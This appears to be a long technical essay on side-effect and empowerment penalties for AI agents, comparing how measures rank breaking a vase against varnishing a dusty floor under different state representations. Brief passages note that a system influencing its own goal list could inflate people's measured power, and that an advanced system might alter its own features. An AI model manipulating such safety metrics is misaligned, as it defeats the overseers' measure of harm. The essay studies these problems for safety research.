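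In their one experiment, Heitzig and Potham placed a robot and a simulated person in a small gridworld. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but could not open it. The robot did not know the person's goal, and its list of possible goals contained every open square. In all five training runs, it still learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The list suited this grid, which contained hardly anything except places to go. If the grid had included a cupboard divided into a thousand tiny squares, each a possible goal, the same formula could have given access to the cupboard more weight than opening the door.

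### The room in goals

To apply the measure to the room, assume that the owner can bring about every state the robot has left open, and that discounting is negligible. As before, nobody can mend the vase. The table gives the number of goals the owner can attain under each of six lists.

| Goals on the list | At the start | After act A: break the vase | After act B: varnish the floor | Greater loss |
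|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two conditions of the vase | 2 | 1 | 2 | Vase |
| The two conditions of the vase and the eight dust patterns | 10 | 9 | 3 | Varnish |
| Each fine state | 16 | 8 | 2 | Varnish |
| Each set that restricts the vase and the dust separately | 765 | 510 | 384 | Varnish |
| Every non-empty set of fine states | 65,535 | 65,280 | 49,152 | Varnish |
| Every non-empty set of vase-only states | 3 | 2 | 3 | Vase |

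With only the two vase goals, the owner has 1 bit of power at the start, 0 bits after the robot breaks the vase and 1 bit after it varnishes the floor. Adding eight dust goals reverses the ranking of the two actions. The owner starts with 3.32 bits and has 3.17 after the robot breaks the vase, but only 1.58 after it varnishes the floor. Varnishing leaves three goals, the two for the vase and the one for the dust's current pattern.

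It also matters whether the dust goals are separate from the vase goals or combined with them. If each goal specifies both a condition of the vase and a dust pattern, the list consists of the 16 fine states, and the owner loses 1 bit when the vase breaks. If the same ten goals are listed separately, the owner loses 0.15 bits. The room and the owner's abilities are the same in both cases.

A designer who does not want to favour any goal might list every possible one. The fifth row does this for the fine representation, where each of the 65,535 non-empty sets of states is a goal. Two examples are "vase intact" and "pattern 3, or a broken vase with pattern 5". Breaking the vase rules out the 255 goals that contain only states with an intact vase. Varnishing the floor rules out 16,383, about 64 times as many.

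If there are N states and the owner can still bring about m of them, the unattainable goals are the non-empty sets containing only the other N − m states. That leaves 2ᴺ − 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ attainable goals, a number that depends only on m once N is fixed. Including every goal therefore amounts to counting states again and gives the same ranking as relative reachability. The differences in bits are tiny because a typical set contains about half of all the states and is easy to attain. Breaking the vase lowers the count by 0.006 bits, and varnishing the floor lowers it by 0.42 bits.

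The last row also includes every possible goal, but defines them over the vase-only states. The three goals are an intact vase, a broken vase, and a vase in either condition. Breaking the vase is now the only act that leaves the owner worse off. Both designers have included every goal their representation can express, yet they get opposite rankings.

### Dust that nobody controls, and people with different lists

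Heitzig and Potham's measure handles one kind of irrelevant detail much better than random rewards do. Suppose the dust drifts by itself and, at some set time, is equally likely to lie in any of the eight patterns, whatever the owner does. Each dust goal now concerns the pattern at that time, so it has a probability of 1/8 and, with ζ = 2, contributes 1/64 to the sum. Together the eight dust goals add 1/8, compared with 2 for the vase goals, and n equally likely patterns would add 1/n. Breaking the vase reduces the sum from 2.125 to 1.125. Details that nobody can control, such as the positions of air molecules, therefore have almost no effect on the measure.

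Varnishing the floor, however, would now count as an improvement. It makes one dust goal certain and raises the sum to 3, which is an increase from 1.09 bits to 1.58. Heitzig and Potham chose an exponent above 1 so that the robot would reduce uncertainty. In this example, the robot would have a reason to fix the dust in place even though nobody minds where it lies.

The list of goals can also affect how the robot treats one person compared with another. *A Fair Objective* combines people's power into a total that gives the least powerful the most weight. When its inequality-aversion parameter, ξ, is 1, the total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−I), summed over people. Two owners, Anna and Ben, might have identical rooms and abilities, while the robot's model contains two vase goals for each of them and eight dust goals for Ben alone. Anna then has 1 bit of power and Ben has 3.32.

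If the robot cannot avoid breaking one of their vases, breaking Anna's gives a total of −0.14 and breaking Ben's gives 0.71, so it will tend to break Ben's. The formula is designed to protect a person's last remaining choice, and Ben seems to have many other choices in this model because it counts choices about dust.

### Taking the goals from the state space

An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges the problem. A separately specified set of goals can distort the measure, either by mistake or through manipulation, for instance if some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader. The paper's conclusion adds the level of detail in the world model and the choice of goals to the things that critics should test, since a convenient but inaccurate choice could lead to wishful thinking. (A system that influenced its own list could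 raise people's measured power by splitting goals they can already attain.)

As a possible remedy, the appendix suggests deriving the goals from the state space, so that nobody has to draw up a list. Each state becomes one goal. This is most convenient if the model has the shape of a tree, in which each state can arise in only one way and never recurs. The person's power can then be calculated backwards from the end:

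2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ Pr(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the probability of arriving in s′ if the person aims for it. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already attained. This formula takes less computation than the original because it has no separate sum over goals. It also gives everyone the same list, so Anna and Ben would have equal power again.

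The remedy still leaves a choice, because someone has to decide what the states are. Suppose one step is enough to bring about any state of the room that is still possible, and there is no discounting. The table gives 2^I, the sum inside the logarithm, for an owner with one or two steps.

| Representation | Steps | At the start | After act A: break the vase | After act B: varnish the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
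| Fine | 1 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| Fine | 2 | 209 | 73 | 6 |
| Vase only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Vase only | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The ranking again depends on whether the states include the dust. With the fine representation, more time widens the gap. Varnishing the floor removes 2.5 bits if the owner has one step and 5.1 if they have two, while breaking the vase removes 0.9 and 1.5. In a tree, a state includes the path that led to it, so moving the dust to pattern 3 and then pattern 5 is a different goal from moving it to 5 and then 3. For models that are not trees, the appendix uses the same formula and treats each possible sequence of future states as a goal, which has the same effect.

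Heitzig and Potham considered single-state goals in 2025, in a version limited to final states, but decided against them. They wrote in a footnote that such goals seem too specific for complex environments and "would not behave well under world model refinements". The objection also applies to the remedy in the 2026 appendix, since refining the model splits a state and so adds goals. The appendix offers this remedy only as an alternative. The main definition keeps a separate list of goals, which Heitzig and Potham hope to obtain from what language models have learned about human goals.

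*A Fair Objective* also mentions a compromise with systems that learn what people want. The robot would start out ignorant of people's goals, update its beliefs as it observes people, and weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it. The weights in Nehring and Puppe's formula would then be unequal. With the list of ten goals, breaking the vase becomes the greater loss once each dust goal has less than a seventh of the weight of "vase intact". But the robot would then rely on beliefs about what the owner wants, and Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to work without them.

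## When an option measure does not depend on the representation

Every measure so far changes its ranking of the two acts when a designer describes the room differently. Krakovna found that the ranking stops changing when the designer builds the measure only from the distinctions that matter to people. This solves the problem with the dust, but somebody has to supply those distinctions, because they can't be inferred from how the room changes over time.

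### Krakovna's definition

Krakovna starts from a true reward function V, which gives every microstate its actual value to people. A representation φ is reward-compatible if it never merges two situations that differ in true value:

φ(s) = φ(s′) implies V(s) = V(s′).

A measure is representation-invariant if it gives the same values under every reward-compatible representation.

The definition cannot cover all representations. One of them has only a single state, where the measured loss is always 0, so a measure that gave the same values under every representation would have to be 0 everywhere.

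Suppose the vase is all that matters in the room, so V is 1 if it is intact and 0 if it is broken. The vase-only and fine representations are then reward-compatible, and the dust-only one is not. A designer can group the eight dust patterns in 4,140 ways for the intact vase and, independently, in 4,140 ways for the broken one, so there are about 17 million reward-compatible representations. The vase-only representation is the coarsest, and all the others refine it. In general, the coarsest reward-compatible representation groups two situations together exactly when they have the same true value.

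If a robot's camera can't detect something that matters, such as the poisonous gas, no representation built on the camera image is reward-compatible. The robot then needs a better sensor before the definition is of any use.

### Checking the claims in the room

Krakovna argues that attainable utility does not depend on the representation if its auxiliary rewards are functions of the coarsest reward-compatible representation. For example, a function might give 1 for having a vase in the room. If a designer later distinguishes green vases from blue ones, having either in the room still gets 1, so the measure stays the same. The owner's reward function is of this kind, so its losses of 1 for breaking the vase and 0 for varnishing the floor are the same in all 17 million representations.

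Even random rewards pass this test if the designer draws one number for "intact" and one for "broken" and keeps those two numbers when refining the representation. The average losses then stay at 1/6 and 0. Varnishing came out worse earlier only because the designer drew a separate number for each fine state.

Relative reachability fails the test as long as it counts single states. The table gives its penalties under four reward-compatible representations.

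| Representation | States | Act A: break the vase | Act B: varnish the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase only | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dust recorded only while the vase is intact | 9 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Dust recorded only once the vase is broken | 9 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Fine | 16 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

Krakovna's solution is to measure how reachable a set of states is. For a set G, let R(x; G) be the agent's highest achievable probability of getting from x to any state in G. The designer takes one set for each state of the coarsest reward-compatible representation and averages the losses in R over those sets. Here the sets are "vase intact" and "vase broken", however many finer states each contains. Breaking the vase makes one of the two sets unreachable, while varnishing it leaves both reachable, so the penalties are 0.5 and 0 in every row of the table. Using sets is not enough by itself, because if the designer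 includes all 65,535 sets of fine states, the penalty again depends on the number of fine states.

The same fix works for the other measures. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does not depend on the representation if the goals are the two conditions of the vase, and neither does empowerment if the sensor registers only the vase.

Krakovna concludes that attainable utility and the set version of reachability are invariant if and only if they are defined over the coarsest reward-compatible representation. The "only if" is slightly too strong, because invariance only requires that the auxiliary functions or sets never separate situations that the coarsest representation merges. For example, an auxiliary function that gives every situation the same reward is invariant, because no act changes what an agent can attain under it, but it protects nothing.

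The coarsest representation can also merge too much. If the owner is equally happy with the vase on the table or on the windowsill, those two situations have the same true value and become one state. A robot that glued the vase to the table would then remove no option, although the owner may prefer the windowsill next year. The reason for preserving options was that people's wants change, so V would have to stand for everything the owner might come to value. The representation would then have to separate any two situations that differ under at least one of those possible values.

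### Grouping states by reward and dynamics

A representation that is right for counting options may be too coarse for predicting them. Suppose the owner wants the vase on the table, but it is locked in a cupboard. If the robot melts down the only key, the true value stays the same for now, so the coarsest reward-compatible representation merges the situations with and without the key. But the owner can get the vase back onto the table only if the key still exists, so the robot has to keep track of the key to work out what it has made unreachable.

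The theory of state abstraction studies which states a model can merge without losing something it needs. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier proposals into one framework. As Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize it, the framework has five types of abstraction, which preserve, from finest to coarsest:

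- the rewards and transitions of each single step
- the value of each action under every policy
- the value of each action under the best policy
- the best action and its value
- the best action alone

Planning in the smaller model gives an optimal policy for the original problem with all but the coarsest type.

The finest type is bisimulation. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, give the standard definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

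- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), so the action earns the same reward in both.
- P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G, so the action is equally likely to lead into each group.

Their example is the video game Asteroids, in which the colours of the asteroids vary at random without affecting play, so two screens that differ only in those colours belong in the same group. Giving every state its own group also satisfies both conditions, so the interesting bisimulation is the coarsest one, which has the fewest groups.

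Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show how to find it. Their algorithm starts by grouping states that have the same rewards. If the same action gives states in one group different chances of ending up in some group, the algorithm splits the group they share. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. In the cupboard example, the action "put the vase on the table" works with the key and fails without it, so the algorithm separates the two situations. Dean and Givan give an example with three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, where the reward depends only on A. B affects the next value of A when A is false, and C never affects A or B. The algorithm reduces the eight states to three: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false.

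If the algorithm starts from the fine representation of the room and a reward for an intact vase, it stops at once with two groups, because the dust affects neither the reward nor the vase. Relative reachability over these two groups gives the correct penalties, 0.5 and 0, even though it counts single states. A designer could therefore begin with any sufficiently detailed model, label its states with their true rewards, minimize it, and then count. The count would still include groups that matter only as means, such as "vase in the cupboard, key available". Exact minimization is also hard. Dean and Givan prove that it is NP-hard for one natural way of describing groups by logical formulas, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) treats it as infeasible in complex environments and uses it only as a guide for training.

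Exact grouping also separates situations whose rewards differ by any amount, however small. Suppose the owner cares slightly about the dust, so that the eight patterns add 0, 0.001 and so on up to 0.007 to the value of the room. All 16 situations now differ in true value, so the coarsest reward-compatible representation is the fine one, and varnishing is again the greater loss.

Bisimulation metrics avoid this by replacing groups with distances. Gelada and colleagues give the formula

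d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ [(1 − γ) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + γ W(s₁, s₂, a)]

where γ is the discount factor. W compares where the action leads from the two states. In a deterministic world it is simply the distance d between the two next states, and otherwise it is the least cost of turning one distribution of next states into the other. In the room, the intact and the broken vase are then 1 apart if the dust is the same, and the two most different dust patterns are 0.007 apart. With these distances, the version of relative reachability that allows for similar states gives a penalty of about 0.32 for breaking the vase and less than 0.004 for varnishing the floor. So the metric supplies the distances that a designer would otherwise have to choose, but it needs to know how much each difference is worth.

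### Without labels, every state merges

Most of this research uses the reward for the agent's task. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) describes a robot pouring a cup of coffee, where the clutter on the counter is a distraction that a good representation should drop. A side-effect penalty, however, should protect that clutter.

It would be convenient if a designer could leave rewards out and let the dynamics alone determine the grouping. The result would then owe nothing to anyone's values. But bisimulation gives a trivial answer in that case. Suppose that no state has a reward or any other label and that the same actions are available in all of them. Put every state into a single group, S, and check the two conditions:

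- All rewards are 0, so R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for any two states.
- Every action leads to some state in S, so P(S | s₁, a) = P(S | s₂, a) = 1.

Both conditions hold, so this grouping, which merges all states into one, is the coarsest bisimulation. Dean and Givan's algorithm would start with this one group and never split it. The argument also holds if every state has the same reward.

The metric collapses in the same way when all rewards are equal. Let D be the largest distance between any two states and Δ the largest difference in reward. By the formula, D is at most (1 − γ)Δ + γD, so D is at most Δ. If all rewards are equal, Δ is 0, and so is every distance. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion from a similar bound by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong for an agent with a fixed policy. This causes trouble in practice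 when rewards are rare, because an agent that has hardly ever earned one measures little difference between its experiences and may merge states that it will later need to tell apart.

The assumption about actions matters because the available actions serve as labels for states, and the designer chooses them. If the robot can choose "break the vase" only while the vase is intact, the list of available actions distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one. But the designer can also make that action always available and have it do nothing to a broken vase. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that a state should technically determine which actions are available, but assume, as is common, that all of them always are.

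Researchers have prevented the collapse in several ways. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a reward for encountering things the agent failed to predict and train the representation to reveal which action the agent took. Liang and colleagues compare predicted rewards instead of actual ones, and because the predictions always contain some noise, the distances stay above 0. The noise lets the agent keep learning until it receives real rewards, but it carries no information about whether vases matter more than dust.

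Allen and colleagues use no rewards to learn their representation. They train one model to infer the action from two successive states, and another to detect whether two states followed each other. In a 6 × 6 gridworld that the agent saw as images, agents using the resulting representation learned as well as agents that received the exact position. This is good evidence that a system can find the structure of its environment without rewards. But in the room, that structure includes the dust. To infer whether the robot has just swept the floor, a model needs the dust pattern before and after. Allen and colleagues also discuss a related method that merges two states only if they can't be distinguished by what precedes or follows them. This method would keep all 16 fine states, because each leads to a different state if the robot does nothing.

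So the dynamics alone yield either a single state or nearly everything the robot can affect. Someone has to add labels to get "vase intact" and "vase broken". *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) allows labels of any kind. In its framework, an abstraction that preserves behaviour has to preserve both the transitions and an observation map, which assigns each state an output. The output can be a reward but need not be. If each state's output is the state itself, no states can merge, and if every state has the same output, all of them can. A map that outputs only the condition of the vase gives the vase-only representation, without rating an intact vase as good or bad.

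### Hedging over several representations

A designer who does not know which representation is right might calculate the penalty under several and use the largest. For relative reachability with the original three representations, this gives 0.5 for breaking the vase and 0.875 for varnishing the floor, so it discourages breaking the vase but discourages varnishing even more.

Adding representations makes the robot more cautious. If an act puts k fine states out of reach, the largest penalty any representation can give is k/(k + 1), which results from keeping those k states separate and merging all the others into one. If the designer includes every possible representation, the penalty is therefore 8/9 for breaking the vase, 14/15 for varnishing the floor, and at least 1/2 for any act that makes even one fine state unreachable, such as striking a match or boiling an egg. Krakovna has pointed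 out that in a chaotic world every action, including doing nothing, is irreversible, and that the worlds that follow two different actions share no exact states. With a description that detailed, the hedge rules out almost every action.

Restricting the hedge to reward-compatible representations helps only slightly. The largest penalties are then 8/9 for breaking the vase and 7/8 for varnishing. The penalty for breaking the vase is larger, as it should be, but only by 0.014, and with 1,000 dust patterns the difference is about a millionth.

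Using the smallest penalty instead means penalizing an act only if it causes a loss under every representation. With the original three representations, neither act is penalized, because the dust-only one omits the vase and the vase-only one omits the varnish. Without the dust-only representation, the penalties are 0.5 and 0, as they should be. But excluding that representation requires the designer to know that the vase matters.

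Walsh and colleagues use a more limited hedge to transfer abstractions from old tasks to new ones. They keep any feature that was relevant in at least one old task. In their example, an agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter. An abstraction that preserves the value of each action under the best policy keeps the position and the colour, and drops the counter. A feature has to affect the rewards of at least one task to be included, so a detail does not get in merely because someone could describe it. For the room, the tasks could be things that people have asked for in similar rooms. The abstraction would leave out the dust until someone asked for a particular pattern, for example to preserve a crime scene. After that, the rule would protect dust patterns in every room.

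### Whether the definition is circular

An obvious objection to Krakovna's definition is that it requires knowledge that a side-effect penalty was meant to make unnecessary. To find the coarsest reward-compatible representation, a designer has to know which situations differ in true value. A designer who knew the true reward function could give it to the robot instead of using a penalty.

But the grouping contains much less information than the reward function. It is the same whether the vase's owner would pay 10 dollars for it, would pay 10,000, or would rather see it broken. If ten yes-or-no features of a house matter, the designer has to name only those ten, whereas a full reward function may need a separate value for each of their 1,024 combinations. Krakovna asks only that designing a useful measure be easier than learning human values in full. She also suggested on AXRP, without much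 confidence, that a separate term for low impact could make a learned reward function easier to interpret, even if that term drew on human preferences.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the distinctions alone do not give sensible penalties. Suppose that the owner cares about the vase and, a hundred times less, about a lamp that either works or is broken. The coarsest reward-compatible representation has four states, and breaking either object permanently makes two of them unreachable, so each act gets a penalty of 0.5. If the lamp also has eight brightness settings and the owner has slight preferences between them, fixing it permanently at one setting gets a penalty of 0.875, more than breaking the vase. The lamp now causes the same problem as the dust did, but this time reward-compatibility does not allow the designer to merge the settings. The designer therefore also needs a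 rough idea of which differences are large and which are slight, though this is still far less than a value for every combination.

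## Putting human distinctions into the state space

A designer who wants to count only the distinctions that matter to people needs a source for them. Researchers have tried writing lists by hand, limiting what a machine can perceive, asking users, studying the condition in which people left the world, and consulting language models.

### Variables chosen by hand

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose describing the world by the values of millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these values. The penalty compares how likely each class of worlds is if someone switches the AI on (X) and if nobody ever does (¬X):

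R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is the list of values in world w. The AI estimates R itself, so nobody has to measure the quantities. They also need not matter to anyone, so the list could include how fast Io rotates. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on a sufficiently varied list. The designer must leave out quantities that differ merely because the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

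A list that might catch an AI taking over the world may still fail to protect a vase. In the version of the room where the dust drifts by itself, it is equally likely to end up in any of its eight patterns. If the list covers both the vase and the dust, breaking the vase lowers the probability of each class with an intact vase from 1/8 to 0, so R is 1/8. Varnishing the floor raises the probability of the present pattern from 1/8 to 1, so R is 7/8. If the list covers only the vase, R is 1 for breaking the vase and 0 for varnishing the floor.

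Lengthening the list also shrinks this penalty. Each added variable halves R if it is as uncertain as a coin toss and the robot does not affect it, so thirty such variables divide R by about a billion. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for softer versions of the maximum. One softer version, half the sum of all the differences, is 1 for breaking the vase and 7/8 for varnishing it, and these extra variables do not change it.

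Variables can also be too coarse. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless oxygen, the AI will prefer the toxic one, because the penalty depends only on total mass.

They raise two general objections. An advanced system may change its own features, and a coarse description leaves the world as chaotic as before. For example, a robot that crosses a room may alter next month's weather, and even coarse descriptions include weather.

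Comparing probabilities partly answers the second objection. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI's choice of apricots over biscuits for a capricious voter's breakfast happens to decide a close election. If the AI could not have predicted which way breakfast would sway the vote, each candidate's chances are the same with and without it, so the penalty is 0. This protection weakens as the AI gets better at predicting such effects. Lindner and colleagues thought the approach promising but knew of no implementation.

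### Seeing only what people see

Krakovna considered another way to deal with air molecules, which is to give the machine sensors no sharper than human senses. The machine would then treat all arrangements of the molecules as the same state, much as people do.

Krakovna's own objection was that human senses can also miss poisonous gas. Suppose a robot can open a valve that permanently fills the room with it. If the robot has only a camera, opening the valve makes no state unreachable. If it also has a gas detector, there are four states, one for each combination of vase and gas, and opening the valve makes two of them unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is 0.5.

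Limiting the robot to human eyesight would not help either. Anyone who kneels down can tell one dust pattern from another, so the robot could still distinguish all 16 states of the room. People disregard the dust because they have no use for the difference, and weakening a robot's sensors does not give it that judgement. Limiting the robot's foresight is no better because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid harmful ones.

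### Asking which features may change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the agent ask its user which features it may change. The agent starts with a list of features, each classed as free to change, locked or unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until the user says otherwise.

Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the agent first works out which answers could affect its plans. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch at the far end of an office. It first plans as if it were allowed to change every feature, and the quickest route crosses a clean carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, meaning it can't be changed, and the new plan moves a box and opens a door. It keeps locking features and replanning until no combination of locks leads to a plan that changes a new feature. The carpet, two boxes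 and one door turn out to be relevant, so the robot doesn't ask about a third box or another door.

If the robot may ask only one question, about at most k features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. A question's maximum regret is the most the robot could lose, whatever the user permits, by asking it instead of another question of the same size. In 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' method always found a question as good as exhaustive search did, in less computing time. A faster greedy method did worse when there were many more relevant features than the robot could ask about.

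In the room, the owner would presumably say that the dust is free to change and the vase is not. A designer could then drop the dust, leaving the vase-only representation. But permission to change something does not include permission to make it unchangeable. An owner may be happy for a robot to move a chair but object if it glues the chair to the floor, so the chair's position belongs in a count of options even though it is free to change. Zhang and colleagues consider a related refinement, in which the robot may open a door if the door is closed again by the end.

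The method also takes the list of features as given. If the list includes the door but not the cat that could escape through it, the user has to think of the cat when the robot asks about the door. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, extends the approach to an agent that keeps asking until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, but asking more questions does not help with a feature missing from the list.

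### Inferring what matters from the starting state

A robot can learn something about people's preferences without asking anyone, because people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before the robot arrives (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*). If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it.

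The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for T steps and that her reward is a weighted sum of features such as the number of broken vases. It considers all the histories that could have led to the state the robot finds and chooses the weights that make that state most likely. It then adds the resulting reward to the task reward. The table compares the algorithm with relative reachability in small gridworlds where the robot knows Alice's starting position.

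| Desired behaviour | Relative reachability | Inference from the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, as Alice has been doing | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, when the task reward mentions the train | Succeeds only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
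| The same, when the task reward does not mention the train | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Fails |

The algorithm fails in the last row because an intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it only if she may have had a chance to break it. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that Alice cares about the vase, and assumes that if she does not care, she would have broken it half the time. Finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 2/3. After ten chances to break it, the probability is about 0.999. But if Alice never came near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the probability stays at 1/2. The algorithm did avoid the distant vase when the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes passed it.

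Shah and colleagues give a larger example. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they did not put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

The algorithm gave no weight to some irrelevant details, such as the train's position. The train moved constantly, but a preference about its position would not help to explain the observed state. Dust that Alice could have rearranged is harder to rule out. If she had no preference, the robot would find pattern 3 about one time in eight, but if she wanted pattern 3, the robot would find it nearly every time. Choosing the weights that best explain the state therefore favours pattern 3, unless a strong prior keeps the weights near zero. (The carpets in the first gridworld got a small positive weight in a similar way, because Alice's likely routes crossed them.) Varnishing would still seem harmless, since it preserves the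 pattern that Alice supposedly likes. But a designer who used these weights to decide which states to merge would have to keep pattern 3 separate from the others.

The algorithm also needs a complete model of how the environment works and a set of hand-coded features, and it infers how much each feature matters. The algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned encoder instead of hand-coded features and learns to simulate human actions backwards in time. Given a single state, it could reproduce a specific skill in simulated robots. However, the learned encoder may not have a feature for vases.

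### Features from language models

Language models have learned from human writing which objects people usually consider relevant to an activity. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use this to choose a robot's features in three steps:

1. A program turns the camera image into a list of objects and their properties.
2. A language model, GPT-4, reads the user's request and decides for each type of object or property whether it is relevant.
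3. An image editor produces a mask that shows the relevant objects and blanks out everything else.

The robot then learns from demonstrations using only the masked image. In a simulation with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, a request might be for "something to drink water out of". With between 10 and 50 demonstrations, robots trained this way succeeded more often than those trained by ordinary imitation. Eighteen people also selected features themselves, and took significantly less time when correcting GPT-4's list than when starting from scratch. The simulator supplied perfect object descriptions. On a real robot, most failures occurred because the captioning program detected an object but could not describe it properly.

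For a side-effect penalty, this mask hides the objects that need protecting. A robot that has to fetch an orange sees the orange but not the vase beside it, unless the request mentions the vase. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses part of this problem. If the user asks the robot to throw away a can, the original method masks out a drill or laptop lying in the way. The newer method looks for pairs of demonstrations that have the same masked image but in which the person behaved differently. Such a pair suggests that the representation has merged two situations the person distinguishes. GPT-4 then proposes hidden preferences that would explain the difference, such as avoiding electronics. If GPT-4 is too uncertain, the robot asks the user.

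This approach did significantly better than the comparison methods in four of nine simulated scenarios. Results in the other five varied too much to establish a difference. Twelve people who tried both approaches found stating a preference in words less effortful and less frustrating than editing a list of features. After a person demonstrated steering around a drill, a real robot also avoided a laptop, which it had not seen in training. This is encouraging for avoiding side effects, because "electronics" is a human category that covers objects nobody had listed. But it worked because the person had demonstrated the detour, and people rarely demonstrate everything they would mind losing.

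More recent methods apply the same idea to agents that work in text. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) groups situations by which simple facts are true in them, such as whether an obstacle is at a certain position. If "the vase is intact" were the only fact used, the result would be the vase-only representation. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further by learning programs that update a few variables and discard the rest of the text. For finding and placing objects in a simulated household, one program keeps the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and the phase of the task. Both methods again include variables only to help the agent do its task.

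Heitzig and Potham hope to draw their list of goals from language models, which would spare designers from collecting data on each individual. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* does not test this idea, and its only formal condition on the list is that every state must belong to at least one goal. The two vase goals meet that condition, but so does a list of all 16 fine states, so the language model would have to leave dust out of the goals.

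### A rug that the model leaves out

A representation can also have too little detail. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) describes an agent that has to push a box to a goal as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything it needs for that task but leaves out a rug on the floor. The agent pushes the box across the rug, dirtying the rug. The clean rug and the dirty rug are the same state in its model, so every measure of lost options gives 0.

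Feedback may not make up for a distinction that the agent's model lacks. Suppose that a rug lies on the direct route in half of the rooms where the agent works, and that a person imposes a penalty of 10 whenever the agent dirties one. The agent cannot tell the rooms apart, so it learns that the direct route carries an average penalty of 5. If a detour carries a penalty of 6, the agent will dirty every rug. If a detour carries a penalty of 4, it will take the detour even where there is no rug. No penalty for dirtying rugs will make the agent take the detour only in the rooms that have one.

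Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore let a person change the environment. The agent shows some of its planned routes, and the person estimates the damage and chooses a modification, such as moving the rug, that prevents enough harm to justify making it. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if it interferes too much with the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) presents this as a complement to learning from feedback. The agent's model doesn't need to include the rug, because the person knows about it. However, the method is meant only for damage that is undesirable but not dangerous, and someone has to notice the damage first.

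### Whether the concepts have to be human

The best argument for using people's own concepts is that a machine's concepts may match them in every familiar situation and differ in new ones. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having an AI learn what "low impact" means while a second AI is switched off, and then apply the concept when the second AI is on. The rule "nothing happens while the second AI is off, and a nuclear war starts once it is on" fits every situation in which the second AI is off. People would dismiss this rule as artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to separate natural categories from artificial ones. They compare it to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Similarly,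 a machine could learn a category that matches "intact vase" in every room its designers have checked but not in the next room.

Describing states in human concepts also lets users contribute. They can answer a question about a carpet or correct a list of household objects, but they could not do the same for a neural network's unlabelled variables.

But people's lives also depend on things they have no concept of. Carbon monoxide killed people long before anyone identified it, and everyone needed oxygen before chemists discovered it in the 1770s. An AI restricted to the concepts of 1700 could have removed the oxygen from a room without detecting any change until people began to suffocate. A reward-compatible representation has to distinguish a room with oxygen from one without it, whether or not anyone has a word for the difference.

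Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different parts of a system. People in 1700 had a concept of staying alive but not of oxygen. A designer could count "the occupant is alive" as an outcome and let the predictive model use whatever variables predict it, including oxygen. So the predictive model doesn't have to use human concepts, and limiting it to them would be dangerous.

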